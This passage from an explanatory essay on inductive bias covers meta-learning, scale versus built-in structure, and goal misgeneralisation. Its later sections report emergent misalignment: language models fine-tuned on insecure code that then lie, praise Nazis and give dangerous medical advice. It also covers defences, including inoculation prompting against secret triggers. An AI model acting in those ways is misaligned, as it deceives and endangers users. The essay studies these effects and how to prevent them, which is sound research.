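They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. With all the text, the meta-trained network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The gap was wider for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 and 57.4. The meta-trained network was also better at most tests of deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". These phrases repeat the same structure,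 and repetition was one of the basic operations in the prior, so this is a sign that the synthetic languages affected how the network learned English.

The two networks had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure. Their starting weights made the difference, and those weights came from data and an objective. This clearly shows that an objective can influence the bias (reading 1), if we count the meta-training objective. But the bias the network acquired may not be the one McCoy and Griffiths chose.

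Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested this with 5,000 formal languages, meta-training some LSTMs mostly on simple languages and others mostly on more complex ones. The two groups generalised about equally well from a few examples, whereas the second group should have done worse if meta-training had transferred the prior.

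Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language, renaming its symbols at random in each episode. A language that requires counting, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, could help as much as all 5,000 languages together. Languages that require only a fixed amount of memory, such as aⁿ, gave no consistent benefit. Meta-training also did not help gated recurrent units (GRUs), a similar network that cannot maintain a counter as an LSTM can. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs had acquired reusable mechanisms such as counters, not a preference for simplicity. They did not look for counters inside the networks, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. The GRU result shows that the same tasks and objective can give one architecture a useful bias and another none. McCoy and Griffiths had similarly found that their method worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs.

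This doesn't contradict the argument from log loss. That argument is about a network that can make any prediction from the past, while MAML only chooses a starting point for a short run of gradient descent.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "prior" because a Bayesian prior normally enters the objective and keeps acting during learning, whereas MAML leaves the objective for each new language unchanged. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to about 50 passes, the training loss fell but the loss on fresh strings tended to rise, most clearly in languages whose training and test strings overlapped little. The starting weights evidently did not restrain the network as a penalty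 in the objective would have.

They also question the original test, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. After training on 1,000 strings from aⁿbⁿ, the network scored perfectly on that test but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which works for every n.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n with the correct ending |
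|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The first row can be read as evidence for either side. Getting from 4 to 51 after ten examples requires a strong and useful bias, although the network still made many errors on the frequent strings. But 10,000 times as much data did not extend the range, so the network had not acquired the rule. Meta-training used short strings, and the bias seems to have limited reach beyond them. Well and colleagues examined only one of the 40 published networks. They also cite 2023 work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, which used meta-learning to train a network to generalise systematically, as showing the same weakness with longer strings.

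### Pretraining on the outputs of programs

Large language models usually acquire their biases from enormous amounts of human text. Several groups have tried to supply part of this bias with synthetic data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) and Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model first on material such as music or formal languages can improve its later predictions of natural language. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs, aiming to approximate Solomonoff induction. The networks could predict algorithmic processes that were not in their training data.

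*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed distribution of programs with one that changes during training. It uses two transformers that both start from random weights. A generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any algorithm, and a learner predicts the bytes that the programs output. The generator earns reward for programs whose outputs would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Noise rarely does this, and neither do patterns that the learner has already mastered. Rewarding the generator for difficult outputs would fail, because random bytes are as difficult as possible to predict and teach the learner nothing.

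The self-play learner was tested on natural data without further training, and its loss on text, images, speech and music fell steadily as computing power increased. Other models trained on one of two fixed distributions. Those trained on random programs, with shorter programs more probable, improved much more slowly. Those trained on random grammars did better than the self-play learner on text and computer code, but worse on images, music and speech. A grammar builds in the nested structure of language, so it gives a stronger bias for a narrower range of data.

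Part of the difference is that useful programs are rare. Cowsik and colleagues found simple arithmetic sequences in 164 million random programs, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had produced examples of all of these by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. A prior that covers every computable pattern is a poor source of training data if most of its samples contain little to learn.

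The experiment did use some natural data. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on web text and DNA, and they picked the reward after trying several at small scale. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses natural data more explicitly. It has a language model search for programs that generate training data, and keeps those whose data best prepare a network for a chosen task. On four datasets of language and code, the selected programs led to lower perplexity than hand-written or randomly altered ones. Because the target task guided the selection, the synthetic data carry information about it.

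Ebtekar and colleagues argue that synthetic data cannot fully explain success on unseen inputs. Even if the training inputs come from a universal distribution over programs, many functions fit them all and behave arbitrarily elsewhere, as in the fair coin problem. If a network that has learned from program outputs also predicts photographs, something must have favoured the functions that extend well from one to the other. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest studying how far successful architectures and algorithms already favour such functions before training. Cowsik and colleagues' comparisons show that the choice of synthetic data matters, but because they don't vary the architecture, they cannot measure how much it contributes.

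### The counting result for many tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting result also applies to experience with other tasks, which is the most natural reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are N tasks, each with its own function from n inputs to k labels, and a learner has seen the complete functions for the first m tasks, which is far more than any real learner sees. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of tasks fit what it has seen. Each of the kⁿ possible functions is the next task's function in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these sequences.

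The proof starts by numbering the possible functions from 0 to kⁿ − 1. A sequence of N tasks is then itself a function, with the N positions in the sequence as inputs and the kⁿ numbers as labels. The learner has seen this function's values at m inputs, so the result for a single task applies directly.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two labels, which gives four possible functions. If a learner has seen two tasks out of three, four sequences fit what it has seen, one for each function that could come third. With 19 inputs and 19 labels, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible functions. Even if the identity has been the right answer a hundred times in a row, each of these functions comes next in an equal share of the sequences that fit.

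Baxter's theorem is compatible with this because it assumes that past and future tasks are independent draws from the same Q, so the first tasks give information about Q and therefore about later tasks. The corollary makes no assumption about how tasks are related. If Q gave every function the same probability, Baxter's bound would still hold, but no small class would have a low loss, so there would be no useful bias to find.

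Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to examine the claim that evolution gave us our biases without anyone supplying one. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all survivors handle these correctly. If the initial population contained all functions in equal proportions, it behaves like the Bayesian learner with a uniform prior. When the fourth day's input is new, only one survivor in 19 passes, the same fraction as on the first day.

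Real evolution did not start from such a population. Ebtekar and colleagues note that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute would be more common from the start. This suggests a weak initial bias may be enough, because experience can amplify it.

We can use the toy model to check how weak a bias can be and still matter. Suppose that one creature in a million computes a random line and the rest compute random functions. After three days, only about one survivor in 50,000 computes the identity, so the bias still has no visible effect. But each new input eliminates 18 out of 19 of the random functions and none of the creatures that compute the identity. After seven different inputs, about 71% of the population computes the identity, and about 73% survives the eighth test. A bias a million times weaker would delay this by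 only about five inputs.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning requires detailed built-in knowledge, and it supports Baxter's view that the hyper-bias can be loose. But the corollary still applies, because the initial population had to favour lines over their rivals. Suppose another one in a million creatures returns the first seven inputs unchanged but gives wrong answers to all the rest. These creatures all survive the first week, and they then outnumber the creatures that compute the identity by about 361 to one. On the eighth day almost the whole population dies. A different group could fail first on the ninth day, and so on. The bias can therefore be very weak, in that almost no creature has it at first, but it still has to give such imitators less weight than the functions they imitate, a preference that the tests they have passed cannot supply.

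## Whether large-scale training replaces built-in structure

In the toy model of evolution, a very weak initial bias was enough because the population then went through many tests. Engineers with billions of training examples can similarly use a general design and have the model learn the structure from the data, or they can design the model around what they know about images or physics. Most experiments compare the two approaches on test data that resemble the training data, where the difference is often small. These experiments provide much less evidence about how the approaches compare on unfamiliar inputs.

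### The case for scale

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI research. He makes four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and can even hold back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

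All four rest on the assumption that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Later, a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes that system. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit the game's special structure. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

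Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering structure and leave out things such as space, objects and symmetries. His own example from computer vision, the convolutional network, keeps one such symmetry but has less built in than the hand-made edge detectors it replaced. The history also doesn't separate the causes of each success. The winning chess program, for instance, had special hardware as well as a different method.

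In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make a bolder claim, this time about the objective. They propose that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward, a number that an agent receives from its environment. An agent needs many abilities to do well in a rich environment, so even a very simple reward could produce them. For example, an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help if it is to maximise its score.

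This is almost a yes to reading 2, but it covers only abilities that the environment rewards. If all the round pebbles on the agent's beach are grey and all the angular ones are white, choosing by colour earns the same reward as choosing by shape. The two rules would lead to different choices only on another beach.

An agent that learns by trial and error has an advantage over a model with a fixed dataset because it can pick up a round white pebble, receive a point and change its rule. Silver and colleagues stress this advantage and expect fixed datasets to be enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. But the agent has to try a white pebble first, and sometimes the first mistake does too much harm. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They accept that such knowledge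 must come from evolution, or from a designer in the case of a machine, rather than from the animal's experience.

"Reward is Enough" conjectures that learning agents will in practice find behaviour that earns a high reward. It gives no guarantee of how much experience this takes, which it says depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the inductive biases. So the hypothesis leaves a role for inductive bias even if reward is the only objective.

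### The case for more structure

Goyal and Bengio start from the problem that the usual guarantees fail when conditions change. Humans often adapt after a few examples, so Goyal and Bengio look to human thought for assumptions that could help a learner do the same.

One bias that Goyal and Bengio propose is the assumption that a change in the world usually affects only a few of the variables people would use to describe it. They contrast E = mc², which should hold whatever else changes, with a rule that a country's economy grows by 5% a year, which may fail if policy changes. A learner that stored these two kinds of knowledge separately would have to relearn only the second kind when conditions changed. They acknowledge that how to combine such biases efficiently in one system is an open question.

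They also point out that general-purpose designs already contain biases, so the choice is how much structure to build in. For example, attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, treats those parts as an unordered set unless engineers add information about their positions.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Goyal and Bengio accept that even a good bias may help less when the dataset is very large, and that the flaws of a bad one are clearest there, so they recommend testing biases on new distributions with few examples. If both sides are right about large datasets, a comparison on plentiful data from a familiar distribution cannot settle the dispute.

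### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Image classification provides the best-known comparison. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and gave them to a transformer as a sequence, like words in a sentence. A convolutional network connects neighbouring pixels in every layer, while the vision transformer has much less of this structure. It learns a code for each patch's position, and these codes start with no information about which patches are neighbours.

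After training, patches that were close together had similar codes, as did patches in the same row or column. The network had learned the two-dimensional layout of a picture from data. Codes that engineers had designed to represent this layout gave no significant improvement.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labelled images, to find out how much data it takes to replace built-in structure. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but did better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, transformers needed a quarter to a half of the computation that convolutional networks needed to reach the same accuracy. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive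 bias".

Later work weakened that conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that well-designed convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared the results with published figures for transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of the same collection.

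| Model | Type | Estimated pre-training cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A hybrid of convolution and attention did slightly better than any of these, with 90.88% in *CoAtNet* (2021).

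Smith and colleagues think their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. They call a design sensible if the network can express enough functions and gradients pass through it stably. But the result also counts against the claim that weaker built-in structure is an advantage at scale. They note that many earlier papers compared transformers with weak convolutional networks, often the original 2015 design. Together, these studies suggest that convolution is unnecessary but harmless when data are plentiful.

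The comparison is not controlled, because the datasets and training methods differ and Smith and colleagues had optimised their networks for the chips in the table. They also found that the network with the lowest pre-training loss was not always the best after fine-tuning. For a fixed amount of pre-training compute, slightly larger networks with shorter training did better on ImageNet. This is another case in which the training loss does not determine how well a model performs on a later task.

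Both teams removed near-duplicates of the ImageNet test images from their pre-training data, so the networks could not score well by memorising copies. ImageNet still does not test the networks under unfamiliar conditions. If a test image shows a cow in a pasture, removing its near-duplicates leaves many other pictures of cows in pastures in the pre-training data.

### Symmetries that networks learn

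Accuracy is an indirect measure of whether training has replaced a particular piece of structure. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured one such structure, equivariance, directly. A function is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For a classifier, whose output has no position, this means each label's score should stay the same when the picture shifts.

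Let f(x, t) be the scores for picture x after a shift by a distance t. Gruver and colleagues' measure of error is

average over pictures of ‖df(x, t)/dt at t = 0‖² / (number of scores).

A classifier's translation error measures how much a very small shift of the image affects its output, and is zero if the shift has no effect. Among 410 trained image classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had smaller translation errors, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the others. The same pattern appeared for rotation and shearing.

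This is surprising because the usual argument for convolution is that it respects shifts, but it does so exactly only when the picture moves by a whole number of pixels. Real objects also move by fractions of a pixel, and then aliasing arises. For example, if eight evenly spaced pixels record a pattern of seven smooth stripes, the recorded values look like a single broad stripe. When the real stripes move slightly to the right, the broad stripe moves seven times as far to the left. Several common layers cause errors of this kind by creating details too fine for their grid, and both types of network contain such layers.

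In one study, larger models, larger datasets and better training methods reduced the error much more than a filter engineers had added to convolutional networks for this purpose. One of these methods blends pictures together or pastes part of one picture into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts. The study compares existing models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change. Many of the training methods also included rotated or sheared copies of pictures, so engineers supplied part of what the networks learned about symmetry.

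Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pre-trained transformer on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. Its error rate was 1.14%, lower than those of four of the six specially designed networks they compared it with. The six networks' error rates ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%, so the best one made 40% fewer errors than the transformer.

What the networks had learned about small shifts was less reliable on unfamiliar data. Their errors were larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers, so the approximate symmetry of convolution did not reduce it. Gruver and colleagues still expect exact constraints to be valuable where a symmetry holds exactly and a model has to extrapolate, as with the rotation of molecules.

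### An exact symmetry at larger budgets

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested an exact constraint. Their networks had to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. The laws involved are the same wherever the scene is and whichever way it faces, provided that the direction of gravity turns with the scene. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose operations respect rotations, translations and reflections exactly, and increased the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With C for the budget, the lowest losses followed the curves

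ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's throughout. At a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, the curves imply that the ordinary network would need about 12 times as much computation to reach the same loss. The experiment never ran out of new training examples, so the built-in symmetry did more than make up for a lack of data.

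If extrapolated, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage could equally stay constant or grow. The largest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ operations, a million times more than the largest run in the study, so any extrapolation to that scale is a guess.

Operation counts also make the equivariant network look more efficient than it was. Its software used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, which could cancel most of the 12-fold advantage. Brehmer and colleagues studied only one task and two designs, and they mention prominent models of protein folding and molecular shape whose developers had found no benefit in built-in symmetry.

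A second experiment fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples. With few examples, the ordinary transformer fell much further behind the equivariant network. Brehmer and colleagues then trained the transformer on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples, using new copies for each pass through the data. After thousands of passes, it did as well as the equivariant network.

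So the training data had replaced a constraint on the architecture, but only because the engineers knew the symmetry and used it to make the copies. The objective, mean squared error, was the same in both cases. The "ordinary" transformer also had some built-in structure. Its design ignored the order in which the pieces of an object were listed and forced each solid object to move as a whole. In early tests, this second constraint improved the predictions substantially.

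### Beyond the training range

Sceptics about scale object that a larger dataset may only make fewer inputs unfamiliar, without improving predictions on those that remain so. This can happen in a network of ReLU units. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The number of regions is finite, so any straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a last region, where the output changes at a constant rate however far the line continues.

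Suppose a network has learned y = x² almost perfectly for inputs from 0 to 10, and continues beyond 10 along a straight line with the slope it had there, 20. At x = 20 it predicts 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 instead of 400. If we extend the training data to 20, this error disappears, but the network now continues from 20 with a slope of 40, so at x = 40 it predicts 1,200 instead of 1,600. In both cases the prediction at twice the training range is 25% too low. Adding more examples inside the range would not change this.

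Whether this matters depends on what people use the network for. If nobody needs an input above 20, the larger dataset has solved the problem, and a supporter of scale can reasonably say that this is what counts. Similarly, a dataset with enough variety could include cows on beaches, in snow and indoors.

However, even a large and varied training set can miss most combinations of features. If pictures differed in 40 independent features with two values each, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and 4 billion pictures could include at most 0.4% of them. A network that succeeds on the rest must have learned something about the separate features that carries over to new combinations. Such success would be evidence against the sceptics, but they could attribute it to the architecture or the optimiser as easily as to the data.

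Freeborn suggests that deep networks often learn real regularities, but as a collection of locally reliable pieces rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. It would explain why a network can do very well on one problem and badly on another that seems easier to people. His cases come mainly from well-defined domains such as geometry, algebra and games, and he leaves language models for separate treatment.

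In the x² example, a designer could also change the architecture by adding a unit that squares its input. The network could then represent the curve exactly and continue it correctly to any distance. But if the true function were x² up to 10 and a straight line afterwards, the ReLU network would be right and the squaring network wrong. Both networks fit every example between 0 and 10, however many there are, so the designer needs some other reason to expect the curve to continue.

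## Which generalisation a fine-tuned language model picks

Two rules can fit the same fine-tuning examples but differ in whether they make a language model helpful or harmful on every other subject. Similarly, two rules that earn an agent the same reward throughout training can lead it to different places afterwards, and two curves that agree between 0 and 10 can differ beyond 10.

### The coin at the end of the level

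Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the first case with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained agents on a wide variety of levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

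In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also get a low reward, but that would be a failure of capability.

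An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often, so success rates should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents reached the coin much more often if 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough. The reward function stayed the same, but the two rules earned different rewards in the new levels. An engineer who has already thought of the rule "go to the end" can easily add such levels.

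Sometimes training needs more variety to change which rule a learner picks. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned the full reward.

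In a third experiment, the agents had to find a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training algorithm. This counts as misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agents to find lines rather than yellow things.

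The CoinRun agents' actor and critic also generalised differently. The actor chose the moves, while the critic estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. A single training run produced two different rules from the same rewards, which is further evidence against reading 2, the claim that data and objective determine how a learner generalises.

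### Insecure code

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can change a language model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that dataset. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The dataset paired programming requests with code containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

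The data fit at least two rules, a narrow one (write insecure code when asked for code) and a broad one (do harm whatever the request). Every request in the dataset is about programming, so the training loss does not depend on how the model answers other questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment in their tests. They suggested that the second was harmless because its answers could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

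*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 24 open-ended questions, and another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of answers were misaligned. This rose to 4.0% after training on insecure code, 19.8% after bad medical advice, 25.3% after bad legal advice and 26.3% after bad security advice. Each figure comes from a single training run.

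*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that these rates can change substantially when a different judge or threshold is applied to the same answers, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

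Fine-tuning itself may also cause some of the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to a chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. One possible reason is that any further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training.

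### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of the broad and narrow solutions. A solution is more efficient if it fits the data with a smaller change to the weights, measured by the norm. It is more stable if its fit better survives small disturbances to the weights, a property much like flatness. Kaczér and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable.

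To obtain a narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original one. For a single prediction, this is

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next word y. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they drift apart. The penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but a little further training without it was enough to bring the misalignment back.

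A toy model shows how a difference in efficiency can arise. Suppose that fine-tuning adjusts two numbers, b and c, which both start at zero. The first affects all answers, while the second affects only code. Pretraining has left the model with a strong general representation of harmful behaviour, so b counts three times:

harmfulness of code = 3b + c
harmfulness of other answers = 3b.

The training data require 3b + c = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at the solution closest to the start, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, which gives other answers a harmfulness of 0.9. The norm of this change is about 0.32. The narrow solution, b = 0 and c = 1, fits the data equally well, but its norm is 1, more than three times as large.

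If pretraining had left a weak general representation, so that b counted only a third instead of three times, gradient descent would end at b = 0.3 and c = 0.9. Other answers would then have a harmfulness of only 0.1. The fine-tuning data and the loss are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from pretraining. Adding the penalty λ(3b)², which discourages changes to other answers, makes the narrow solution the only minimum in both cases. (The toy model cannot illustrate stability, because all solutions of a linear model are equally flat.)

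Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning rate schedules. No schedule meaningfully reduced broad misalignment while keeping the training loss similar or lower. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so another optimiser might still find a narrow solution.

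They also found evidence that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. From the original model's activations (the internal numbers it computes) on each question, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. The training data could explain much of the rest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause of the broad generalisation as contested.

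### Changing the loss, the activations or the data

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent broad misalignment during training. They wanted to keep the narrow behaviour, because a good method should let customers fine-tune a model for unusual purposes. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions (broad) and to new questions from the training domain (narrow).

| Training | Insecure code, broad | Insecure code, narrow | Bad legal advice, broad | Bad legal advice, narrow |
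|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08 | 2.96 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| No intervention | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.21 | 8.73 |
| Steering with an "evil" direction | 0.08 | 51.28 | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.92 | 53.17 | 16.46 | 18.07 |
| Selected extra examples | 0.30 | 52.80 | 0.79 | 21.73 |

The KL penalty acts like a prior centred on the original model. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it opposed the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. It could also block harmless learning, though it did no harm on questions in Faroese. When they fine-tuned the model on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, it got 30% of the answers right after ordinary training and none with the penalty.

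Other methods change the activations during training and leave the training examples alone. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, in which an engineer finds a direction v that corresponds to an unwanted concept and removes it from the activations. If h is an activation vector and v has length 1, ablation replaces h with

h − (h·v)v.

In the toy model, ablating the general representation during training would remove the term 3b. Gradient descent would then have to fit the data with c alone, and b would still be zero when the engineer restored the representation. Training would therefore produce the narrow solution, even though the data and the loss were the same.

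The steering in the table works in the opposite way. Kaczér and colleagues computed an "evil" direction from the difference between a model's average activations when it followed an evil prompt and when it followed a helpful one. They added this direction to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The added direction already makes the answers more harmful, so training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce harmful answers. The steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also removed most of the narrow behaviour on legal questions. Models trained on insecure code kept their narrow behaviour, perhaps because it depends less on that direction.

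The selected extra examples gave the best balance. To find them, Kaczér and colleagues used several models already misaligned by other datasets, and chose ordinary questions whose good answers these models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. Adding 5% of such examples raises the loss of the broad rule while hardly affecting that of the narrow one, much as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. The method needs misaligned models for comparison, so someone must already have seen the unwanted generalisation.

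### Inoculation prompting

Two groups found in October 2025 that engineers can also change how a model generalises by changing only the instructions in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When they tested the new model without the instruction, it almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to use Spanish without capitals.

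Tan and colleagues applied the same approach to emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code, but the model kept the narrow behaviours. An instruction of similar length that only mentioned writing code had no such effect, so the content of the instruction mattered.

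Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. In the toy model, if the instruction supplies 0.9 of the harmfulness that the data require, training has to supply only 0.1. Once the instruction is removed, the harmfulness of other answers is 0.09 instead of 0.9. The toy model also predicts that the code would become almost harmless once the instruction is removed, but it did not. Tan and colleagues think this may be because their instruction targeted general malice, not insecure code.

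Another of their experiments shows that the effect depends on earlier training. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used that sentence as the instruction while training the model on Spanish answers in capitals, and the sentence worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

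Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on a problem much like cows and grass. A model had to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a 3 or 4 and the others always had a 0, 1 or 2, while the test data reversed this pattern. The best instruction told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named a different concept did much worse.

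One proposal is to choose the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Across the instructions tried, this strength correlated with how well inoculation worked, at 0.90 on the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. The rule failed for a model that did not yet follow instructions. Small changes of wording can also matter. In one task, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective.

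With inoculation, the answer to reading 1, the question of influence, is clearly yes if we count the instructions as part of what the objective scores. The loss function and the desired outputs stay the same, but the designer has to know enough about the unwanted rule to describe it, at least vaguely. Tan and colleagues prevented a model from learning to misbehave in response to a secret trigger without naming the trigger. Their instructions said that the model was evil only when the request contained "an unusual token". Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

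### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

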